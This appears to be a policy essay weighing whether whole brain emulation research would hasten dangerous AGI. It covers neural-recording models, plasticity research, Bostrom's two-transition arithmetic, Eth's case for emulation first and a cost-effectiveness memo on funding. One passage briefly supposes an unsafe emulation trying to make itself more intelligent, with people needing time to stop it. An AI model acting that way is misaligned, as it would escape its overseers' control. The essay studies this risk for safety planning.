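The most direct way to use neural recordings in AI is to train a large network on them. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024), the report of a second Foresight meeting, describes several plans to do this. Patrick Mineault compared a million hours of recordings with a trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models learn from, and thought there might already be nearly enough data. This comparison equates each second of recording with about 280 tokens, which may be too high because the recordings come from many animals and researchers have to match neurons between them.

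At the same workshop, Catalin Mitelut proposed recording freely roaming rodents and training a model to predict their behaviour and brain activity, as language models predict text. If this worked, a team might not need to study the brain's mechanisms in detail, and would then have a system that behaved somewhat like an animal but that nobody could explain. This is close to the original worry about neuromorphic AI. Benson-Tilsen regards connectomics-based emulation as somewhat safer than training models this way.

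The evidence that such models would improve AI is weak. In the 2020 discussion, the participant who expected developers to use brain data cited a network that reconstructs pictures from the brain activity of people looking at them. This suggests that recordings contain usable information about images, but developers can get far more from photographs at almost no cost. For recordings to improve AI, a network would have to learn something from them that it doesn't learn from photographs, text and video, such as how to plan or how to learn from few examples.

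### Structure-to-function models

Kording and colleagues call their proposed structure-to-function model a compiler, after the programs that translate software into instructions a computer can run. It would take a detailed image of a neuron or synapse and estimate the numbers a simulation needs, such as how strongly and quickly a synapse acts. Because synapses that look alike can behave differently, the compiler would give a range of likely values for each number.

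To train it, researchers would have to measure how pieces of living tissue respond to stimulation, drugs or genetic changes, and then image the same pieces. Kording and colleagues say that suitable paired data don't yet exist, and they think a useful dataset would have to cover hundreds of synapse classes and cell types, each under several conditions. This may be achievable because researchers would not have to repeat the slow recording step for every new brain. The scale of electrical recordings doubles about every seven years, while imaging is getting cheaper much faster.

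Kording and colleagues suggest testing the idea first on the retina, where researchers can control the incoming light and record the resulting spikes. They say the programme fails if the method can't work even there. A second test, on the roundworm, would show whether molecular detail improves predictions beyond what the wiring alone provides. Success in either test would still leave a large gap between these small systems and larger brains. According to the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 (2025), the available evidence comes only from millimetre-sized organisms, and any generalisation to larger brains is speculative.

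A compiler would greatly help emulation, which needs these numbers for a whole brain. An AI developer has little use for the exact strength of each synapse in one mouse. But the compiler would also show which biological details a simulation can leave out, which a developer would need to know to make a copy of a circuit that takes little compute to run.

Structure-to-function research could also make older maps more useful. If a laboratory publishes a map with molecular labels in 2030 and someone completes a good compiler in 2040, anyone who kept the data can turn it into a running circuit. Byrnes's argument that maps of the cortex reveal little would therefore be weaker if this research succeeded. Even then, a compiled circuit would lack the brain's long-term learning unless the compiler also predicted plasticity. Kording and colleagues hope to predict plasticity too, but a single image can't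 show how a synapse changes over days.

AI developers would probably hear about progress early, because Kording's co-authors include Marblestone, Payne, Shiu and Joshua Vogelstein, a co-founder of Flourish.

Some research on these methods doesn't need brains. At the 2023 workshop, one group proposed removing information from an artificial neural network, as an imperfect scanner would, and then trying to restore its abilities. Another proposed converting artificial networks into realistic simulated brain tissue and testing whether a reconstruction method could recover the original networks. Because the researchers would already know the original networks, they could measure how well their methods worked without revealing anything about the brain.

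### Models of plasticity

Models of how the cortex learns would probably be the most useful input for AI. Byrnes calls the brain's large-scale learning algorithms more or less the "secret sauce" of human intelligence, and expects people to start building superhuman AGI almost as soon as someone understands them. An emulation would need the same algorithms, along with a particular person's wiring, cell properties and inborn drives.

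Dmitri Chklovskii's work, which he presented at both Foresight workshops, could contribute to brain emulation and to neuromorphic AI. He models a neuron as a feedback controller, which adjusts its output in response to the effects of its earlier output. Such a neuron could learn from local information. It wouldn't need backpropagation, the method standard deep learning uses to work out how each connection should change by passing error signals back through the network. Chklovskii wants to put this model at every node of a connectome to simulate a brain, but he also presents it as a building block for artificial neural networks.

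The workshop reports give no evidence that networks of these neurons learn better than ordinary networks. The case that plasticity research would speed up AI is also indirect. Brains learn from much less data than language models and keep learning throughout life, so their learning rules seem worth copying. But backpropagation works very well on computers, and the brain's rules may be a compromise due to the limits of living cells. The brain might also need less data partly because of its inborn wiring and drives, which a learning rule wouldn't include.

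Research on plasticity would at least give developers some understanding of how their AI learned, which a team that trained a network on recordings might lack.

### Computing power and the order of arrival

Researchers learn nothing about brains from having more computing power, and it helps developers of every kind of AI. Cheaper computing is most likely to help trained AI first, because its developers can use more computing power immediately, while emulation researchers have to wait for data.

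It would also affect how suddenly emulation arrived. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) generated 100,000 possible futures in which emulation arrived once computing power, scanning and neuroscience were all good enough. Computing power came last in 56% of them, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With a different set of historical data on computing costs, the figures were 32%, 51% and 17%. The model also relied on Sandberg's guesses about research, so the percentages are weak evidence of what will happen. Since then, the human-sized simulations in China have made it less likely that computing power will come last, at least if simple neuron models are enough.

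Sandberg's account of what each order would mean is more useful. If computing power comes last, people will see emulations of small animals well before anyone can afford a human one, so they will have plenty of warning. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could come suddenly after decades of apparent failure, and by then computers might already be able to run enormous numbers of copies. If scanning comes last, most emulations may be copies of a few people.

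Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the risk probably depends on the order of the research before emulation. They think emulation would generally be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. With less confidence, they suggest that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may also be safer, because more emulations would then exist at the start.

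Eckersley and Sandberg thus agree with the 2020 suggestion that scanning should come before understanding, but for a different reason. They were considering how emulations would affect the world once they existed, whereas the 2020 suggestion was meant to prevent neuromorphic AI from arriving first.

These two aims can conflict. Suppose that scanning and neuroscience are ready in 2040, but computers powerful enough for a human emulation don't arrive until 2050. This gives people ten years of warning. However, Byrnes guesses that running the brain's learning algorithms directly might take a hundredth of the computing power, which would be available about ten years earlier if computing power doubles every 18 months. The order that makes emulation most gradual could therefore let neuromorphic AI arrive in 2040, ten years before emulation.

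If understanding came last instead, emulation and neuromorphic AI might become possible at nearly the same time, but the change could be very sudden. Someone who worries most about neuromorphic AI should therefore prefer this order, but if the main worry is a sudden flood of emulations, it would be better for computing power to come last.

Eckersley and Sandberg also tentatively favour open research and free software, provided that people can secure the computers that run emulations. If those computers are easy to break into, openness may be more dangerous. Securing them would not answer Benson-Tilsen's objection that AI developers could legally use the published results.

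### How people in the field rank the routes

The 2023 workshop ended with a vote on which of eight projects was most promising. A survey of scanning methods came first, followed by a plan to emulate the simplest possible set of neurons and check that a memory survived. A project on making AI safer with brain–computer interfaces, which connect a brain directly to a computer, came third. A "lo-fi", or low-detail, mouse upload came sixth. That team would have filmed a mouse throughout its life, trained a network to behave the same way, and scanned the mouse's brain to check the result.

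The vote is weak evidence about safety. Participants were choosing which projects would get grants of $1,000 to $3,000, and the survey would cost at most $50,000, compared with about $10 million for the mouse. Foresight Institute reports no consensus on whether the neuroscience behind emulation would speed up AGI without making it safer.

About sixty people at the 2024 workshop compared several routes. They estimated that a high-detail human emulation would cost $2–4 billion and take about ten years of research, while a low-detail one would cost $1–2 billion and take seven years. Rao calls such figures ballpark estimates, and elsewhere in the report the low-detail group allows up to 20 years for a comprehensive human model. The high-detail group considered its own route safer. It wasn't a neutral judge, but its argument is reasonable, because a low-detail team has to rely more on training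 to fill in the model.

On the low-detail route, neuromorphic AI might be the intended product rather than a byproduct. One benefit listed in the workshop's comparison is human-like intelligences that would be easy to modify and compatible with standard AI methods. The risks it lists include a lack of data, unreliable behaviour in unfamiliar situations and deliberate misuse. It doesn't list faster development of unsafe AGI, although that appears as a risk of a separate route called "brain-like AGI". The omission looks like an oversight, because a model that already works with developers' own methods would be the easiest for them to adopt.

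Some of them would be paying attention. Astera's Jed McCaleb attended the 2024 workshop.

### The inputs compared

The judgments below assume that researchers publish their results.

| Input | What it reveals | Would it help build AI before it helps build an emulation? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring maps of the cortex | Mostly the results of learning | Probably only a little, but more if training or a compiler can supply the missing values | Moderate: good samples exist and have been of little use to AI so far |
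| Wiring maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem | The circuits behind drives | Probably not for ability; perhaps for safety | Weak: a plausible argument that nobody has tested in AI |
| Recordings of activity | What cells represent, but often not how they work | Possibly, because AI needs only settings that work | Weak: text and pictures are far cheaper |
| Large models trained on recordings | How to predict activity, perhaps without explaining it | Yes, if they learn abilities that other data don't teach | Weak: good predictions, but no new ability for AI |
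| Structure-to-function models | How neurons and synapses behave, and which details matter | Mostly indirectly, by turning maps into running circuits | Weak: the paired data don't yet exist |
| Models of plasticity | How the brain learns | Yes, probably more than any other kind of brain research | Moderate: a strong argument, but few direct tests |
| Computing power | Nothing about the brain | Yes, but mainly trained AI | Strong: developers already use all kinds of AI that depend on it |

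## Whether to slow, redirect or speed up brain emulation research

Whether any of these inputs deserves funding depends on premise 4, that the chance and benefit of reaching emulation first would not make up for the harm along the way. In the break-even calculation, the benefit was a single number, e, the chance of a good outcome if emulation comes first. Bostrom pointed out that a good outcome would also require surviving a later transition.

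### Two transitions

Bostrom expected AI not based on the brain's design to become more powerful than any emulation. Building emulations first would therefore mean two transitions, one to emulations and a later one to that AI. Building the AI first would mean only one, because any later emulations would be weaker than the existing AI.

Suppose a direct transition to AI carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, leaving a 60% chance of getting through. If emulation comes first with a 10% risk, and the later transition to AI carries a 30% risk, the chance of getting through both is 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%, slightly better than going directly to AI. With a later risk of 35%, the chance falls to 0.9 × 0.65 = 58.5%, which is slightly worse. The two routes are equally safe when the later risk is one third. These numbers are only illustrative, but emulation could be fairly safe in itself and still leave people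 worse off, unless it also made the arrival of AI a good deal safer.

According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom gave several reasons why developing brain emulations first might make the later transition to AI safer. Emulations would already be numerous and fast, so the new AI would be less of a shock. They would also be closer to the AI in ability than biological humans are, which would probably make it easier to control. The group that led in emulation might also extend its lead far enough to develop AI without much interference from rivals.

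If a push for emulation does produce emulation first, the chance of a good outcome rises by only three percentage points. With the 85:15 split from the 2011 workshop, that happens 15% of the time, so the expected gain is 0.45 points. Neuromorphic AI comes first the other 85% of the time, and it would cancel the gain if its chance of a good outcome were only about half a point below 60%. On these figures, premise 4 holds unless neuromorphic AI is nearly as safe as the AI it displaces, or safer.

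Bostrom's case for promoting emulation is stronger for people who are pessimistic about controlling AI, expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time, and want superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late. It is also stronger for people who worry less about neuromorphic AI, a second transition, or power ending up divided among many competitors.

Pessimism about a direct transition to AI strengthens the case for emulation. If the direct transition carried an 80% risk instead of 40%, emulation with a 10% risk of its own would only have to bring the later risk from AI below about 78% to reduce the total risk, so almost any help from the emulations would be enough.

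### Eth's case for emulation first

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, agreed that AI would probably surpass emulations and that the later transition would be riskier. Eth still thought it better to develop emulation before de novo AI, mainly because emulated people could do much of the work of making that AI safe.

Eth draws the expected safety of different kinds of AI as a J-shaped curve, with de novo AI, the least brain-like, on the left. As designs become more brain-like, they get messier and harder to give chosen goals, so safety falls and is lowest for neuromorphic AI. Safety rises again as designs approach a complete copy of a brain, and ends higher than it started, because compassion and other human values are copied too. The curve is a sketch of Eth's expectations and contains no data.

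Eth thought emulation was safer partly because its makers would not have to define fairness or happiness, as the makers of a de novo AI might. Psychologists and psychiatrists could screen an emulation for antisocial tendencies. An unsafe emulation would also be less dangerous at first than an unsafe de novo AI, since the world already has billions of human-level minds and none has taken over. The brain's tangled structure would probably slow an emulation's attempts to make itself more intelligent, giving people more time to stop it.

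For the later transition, Eth imagines people choosing unusually able and ethical humans to copy. With enough hardware, the copies could think far faster than biological humans. Eth cites an estimate of about 1,000 times faster from the economist Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* describes a society of emulations. The copies could also give an AI in training much more feedback on human values than biological humans could in the same time. Eth reasons that if the copies couldn't make AI safe, biological humans would be even less likely to succeed.

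Eth also finds a reason for doubt in Hanson's book. Once emulations cost less than human workers, employers would copy the most profitable people, who may not be the most ethical. Hanson expects these emulations to be smarter, more patient and better coordinated than most people today. But they would live in a much more competitive economy, where firms racing to build AI might treat safety work as optional.

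Eth therefore considers speeding up emulation good only if it makes emulation more likely to come first without doing the same for neuromorphic AI. Eth's candidate for research that would meet this condition is nanoscale neural probes, sensors small enough to measure what happens inside and between neurons in a living brain. Nobody had yet developed probes that could take these measurements across whole circuits. Much of the brain's processing happens at such small scales, for example in synapses and dendrites, and some 200 less common signalling chemicals take part in it. Eth concludes that emulation is unlikely without the probes. Neuromorphic AI might be possible without them, because its builders need only general principles and can fill the gaps with their own algorithms.

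The probes would help neuromorphic AI too, and could bring it ahead of de novo AI. Eth answers that neuromorphic AI and emulation would probably arrive close together, while de novo AI could arrive at quite a different time. Suppose neuromorphic AI would arrive in 2050 and emulation in 2052, and de novo AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2030 and 2070. Neuromorphic AI then has a 50% chance of coming first. If the probes bring it forward by two years and emulation by five, the dates become 2048 and 2047. Emulation then has a 57.5% chance of coming first, and neuromorphic AI has none. But if the probes bring both forward by two years, their order stays the same, and neuromorphic AI's chance of coming first rises to 55%.

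The case for probes therefore holds only if they help emulation considerably more than they help neuromorphic AI, which is doubtful. A probe that could record synapses changing in a living animal would be excellent for working out how the brain learns, and the brain's learning rules are probably what AI developers could use most. Emulation may not even need the probes. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that scans of dead tissue and experiments on small samples of living neurons could supply enough detail, and the hope for a structure-to-function model rests on a similar idea.

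### Emulation after AGI

Bostrom's timing condition has become much harder to meet because AI that uses no brain data is advancing quickly, and its developers are unlikely to wait for neuroscience.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo by the LessWrong user djbinder, concludes that emulation will almost certainly come too late. Experts forecast human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, and by emulation they generally mean a simulation that runs for a few seconds. By contrast, djbinder expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten.

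Even with AGI, researchers would have to grow neurons in the laboratory and test them to learn how they change over time before they could emulate a human brain. djbinder thinks this would take 3 to 12 months. Checking the method on mice would add 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain another 2 to 4. These steps mostly have to happen in order, so the total is 7 to 20 months. djbinder thinks it could take about six months if nearly everything works the first time, but considers more than a year realistic.

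The memo also questions how useful the first emulations would be. Each would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, costing $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and would run at up to about five times human speed. Adding processors would not make it much faster, because every processor has to finish its share of each 0.1-millisecond step before any can begin the next. At that speed, the four-year lead in Salamon's example would provide 20 years of working time instead of 4,000. The advantage of Eth's fast-thinking safety researchers would shrink in the same way. A simpler model of neurons might permit higher speeds, but by then AGI would be doing similar work far more cheaply.

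Eth and djbinder also disagree about how much small errors in an emulation matter. Eth thinks they would probably be tolerable, because brains withstand small disturbances. djbinder accepts this for moment-to-moment brain activity, since patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, but considers learning and mood more delicate. Antidepressants change how people process emotion, lack of sleep damages memory, and changing one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects a person's style of thinking. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore talk sensibly while gradually becoming a different person. The evidence about learning and mood seems more relevant to safety, because an emulated safety researcher would have to remain trustworthy for months.

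### Three tenths of a basis point

According to djbinder's memo, emulation can reduce the risk from AI only if governments impose a moratorium on further AI development that lasts long enough for someone to build an emulation. The memo estimates how much early funding would reduce existential risk in that case, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
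| Time that $100 million spent before AGI would save afterwards | 0.3 months |
| Chance that this saving makes the difference between finishing before the moratorium collapses and finishing after | 0.3% |
| Chance that emulations are useful for safety and that a moratorium happens | 10% × 10% = 1% |
| Reduction in risk if emulations arrive in time | 1,000 basis points |
| Expected benefit of $100 million | 0.003 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points |
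| Benefit per $1 billion at that rate | 0.3 basis points |

The 0.3 months comes from djbinder's guess that, if AGI is five years away, everything the field does before then will save about one month afterwards. djbinder attributes 30% of that saving to the $100 million.

The 0.3% comes from a simple model. Let h be the chance each month that the moratorium collapses, T the months needed to build an emulation, and Δ the months saved. The chance that the moratorium lasts almost long enough, and collapses in just the period that the early funding saved, is roughly

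hΔe^(−hT)

With T = 12 and Δ = 0.3, this is greatest, at about 0.9%, when the moratorium lasts 12 months on average. It falls to about 0.2% if the average is ten years, because the emulation will probably be finished anyway, and to about 0.04% if the average is two months, because the moratorium will almost certainly collapse too soon. djbinder uses 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be ideal.

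The result depends heavily on the two 10% guesses. Raising the chance that emulations would be useful to 50%, and the chance of a moratorium to 30%, gives 4.5 basis points per billion dollars, 15 times as much. Cost-effectiveness also depends on the size of the grant. djbinder expects the first $10 million to save half as much time as $100 million would, which makes it five times as cost-effective and possibly worth spending. A billion dollars would save only half a month.

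The memo separately considers the harm from AI arriving sooner, and finds it negligible. djbinder guesses that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.21% of a year, so AI would arrive about 0.8 days sooner. If brain research had a one-in-five chance each decade of producing a breakthrough worth five years of AI progress, the 3% would rise to 10%, and the 0.8 days to about 2.5.

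The $100 million investment would lose only 0.8 days of preparation, but its benefit is also tiny, at 0.03 basis points. If one more year of preparation would lower the risk of catastrophe by over 0.14 percentage points, the harm from losing those 0.8 days outweighs that benefit. Many people who worry about AI would expect a year to lower the risk by much more than that. On djbinder's figures, they should think the investment slightly harmful, though both sides of the comparison rest on guesses that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

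### If development continues, and if it pauses

One commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argued that leaks from emulation research hardly matter. In the commenter's view, AI companies are progressing so rapidly that, unless governments ban AI research, these companies will reach superintelligence whether or not they learn anything from brains. The commenter added that if governments do ban it, funding emulation would be the safest next step.

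As long as AI development continues, trained AI will probably reach the important thresholds first, and only a very large finding about the brain would change which kind of AI arrives or when. The main exception is if progress in trained AI slowed for a long time on some ability that brains have, such as learning continually. A finding that supplied the missing ability would then matter a great deal, and several companies would be ready to use it.

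Benson-Tilsen rejected the second part, replying that "WBE research is AGI research". A pause is hard to maintain because small groups can keep discovering better algorithms without large computers, and research on how brains produce intelligence is a likely source of such discoveries. A new learning rule in a neuroscience laboratory would be much harder for inspectors to detect than processors in a data centre. An emulation programme could keep producing such algorithms legally, with public money, throughout the pause.

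Leaks from emulation research would therefore do the most damage during the same pause that gives emulation its best chance of being useful. djbinder's model leaves this risk out, but it is easy to add. Saving 0.3 months out of 12 shortens the wait for an emulation by 2.5%. An equally small relative increase in the monthly chance that the moratorium collapses, say from 1% to 1.025%, would cancel the benefit. Nobody knows whether $100 million of emulation research would raise the chance by that much.

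The definition of the pause would matter too, because restricting only today's methods could push money and talent toward brain-inspired AI, including the kind that worries Benson-Tilsen. Byrnes warns that researchers working on alternatives to language models can easily present themselves as allies of people who want to pause AI, since neither group likes language models. He thinks most of these researchers are sincere but mistaken.

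Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes also disagree about how long a pause could last. Benson-Tilsen thinks that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay AGI considerably, and he sees a better than 50% chance that it is more than 20 years away. Byrnes puts that chance somewhat below 50%. He doubts that anyone could stop basic research, and points out that it is still legal to study cheaper ways of enriching uranium. When the United States put export controls on an algorithm, the controls failed and a court struck them down. If Byrnes is right, a pause might slow the companies with the largest computers without preventing dangerous discoveries about the brain.

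An agreement might also slow AI without stopping it. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduce an interview about a plan for the United States and China to slow down together, under which only 8% of Americans would still be in paid work by the mid-2030s. AI that capable could greatly speed up emulation research, but it could also help people turn partial results into better AI.

### Stopping

Benson-Tilsen would rather nobody aimed at human emulation at all, whereas the 2011 workshop advised only against accelerating it. This position would still leave most of neuroscience alone, since Benson-Tilsen objects to work that noticeably erodes the "security-through-obscurity" of the brain's algorithms and welcomes research that might raise human intelligence. Bostrom likewise said that enhancing people's biological cognition first was perhaps the most attractive path to superintelligence.

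Eth argues that trying to slow risky research is usually a mistake, because far more people work on risky technologies than on safeguards, so one more person achieves more by working on safeguards. Calls to slow down also face opposition from vested interests, may lead researchers to dismiss every safety concern as alarmism, and tend to persuade only the most careful people to leave. These are good objections to slowing AI or neuroscience in general, but they apply less to emulation, a field of a few hundred people with little funding, where persuading a few funders might be enough. However, Flourish and Astera don't depend on those funders and would presumably carry on.

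### Funding only selected inputs

Byrnes wants funders to support maps of the regions that supply the brain's drives, and to avoid work on how the cortex learns. Marblestone and Payne's five-brain proposal is the most developed plan of this kind, although it would map the cortex too. Byrnes, who had some part in the proposal, says a White House document on funding priorities has cited it. Eth also favors selective funding, but for neural probes, a tool that Byrnes's reasoning counts against.

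Byrnes thinks such maps would be useful even if AGI does not come soon. He imagines a bare-bones human connectome in about 2040, or 2050 if money is short, followed by years of analysis. This work takes a long time however many people join it, so he would start now to have the data ready if AGI comes late. Benson-Tilsen illustrates the opposite view with deliberately rough numbers, saying that an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within ten years would not be worth shortening a 30-year pause to 28 years. So they disagree partly about how much the maps would speed up AI, which Byrnes expects to be very little.

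If AGI arrives within five years, a brain map that takes five years to make will contribute almost nothing before then. Smaller projects look better on that timescale. One example is testing reconstruction methods on artificial networks, which reveals nothing about brains. djbinder's estimate that the first $10 million is the most valuable also supports smaller projects.

### Withholding results

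A project could continue but withhold the findings that would most help AI developers. Benson-Tilsen objects to publishing even a mouse connectome, but doubts that a fully secret project could produce a human emulation. Partial secrecy might be more practical. For example, a funder could publish maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem but give only approved researchers access to measurements of how cortical synapses change.

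Restricting access would slow the science, because outsiders find errors and build tools that the original team didn't think of. It would also go against the field's habit of posting its maps online for anyone to download. And a funder would have to judge in advance which findings are dangerous, when even Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen couldn't agree about connectomes. Restricting access probably makes most sense for data on plasticity, where the case that AI developers would benefit is clearest and they would have few other large datasets to use.

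### Pressing ahead

Schons calls for "a concerted effort to industrialize the whole pipeline of neuroscience", largely for scientific and medical reasons. Researchers could change any part of a working brain model and see what happened, and the model would be closer to biology than ordinary AI is. These benefits don't require emulation to arrive before AGI, so the memo's pessimism about timing mostly doesn't affect them. They could justify a good deal of work on flies, fish and mice even if emulation did nothing to reduce the risk from AI.

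The commenter who wanted to fund emulation after a ban on AI had proposed working up from flies to small primates, and thought progress would be much easier to check this way than in AI alignment. The commenter also expected a superintelligence grown from an emulated chimpanzee to be much better aligned than one produced by enlarging current models. Benson-Tilsen thought this hardly relevant because, as with the enlarged mouse cortex, other people could train the model less carefully.

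In *Digital people could make AI safer*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one participant doubted that emulation would come first but thought the neuroscience might be useful much earlier, for instance through fast brain–computer interfaces that help with alignment. Benson-Tilsen also expects early results, and fears them because they would come early. Interfaces that let people work more closely with AI would be a benefit, but the brain recordings involved could also be used to train a model.

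80,000 Hours would like more people to work on emulation but is not sure that speeding it up would be good. It is more confident about research on how to govern the technology, which would be useful whether emulation comes early, late or after AGI. When it published its profile, it knew of nobody working full time on whether people should pursue emulation at all.
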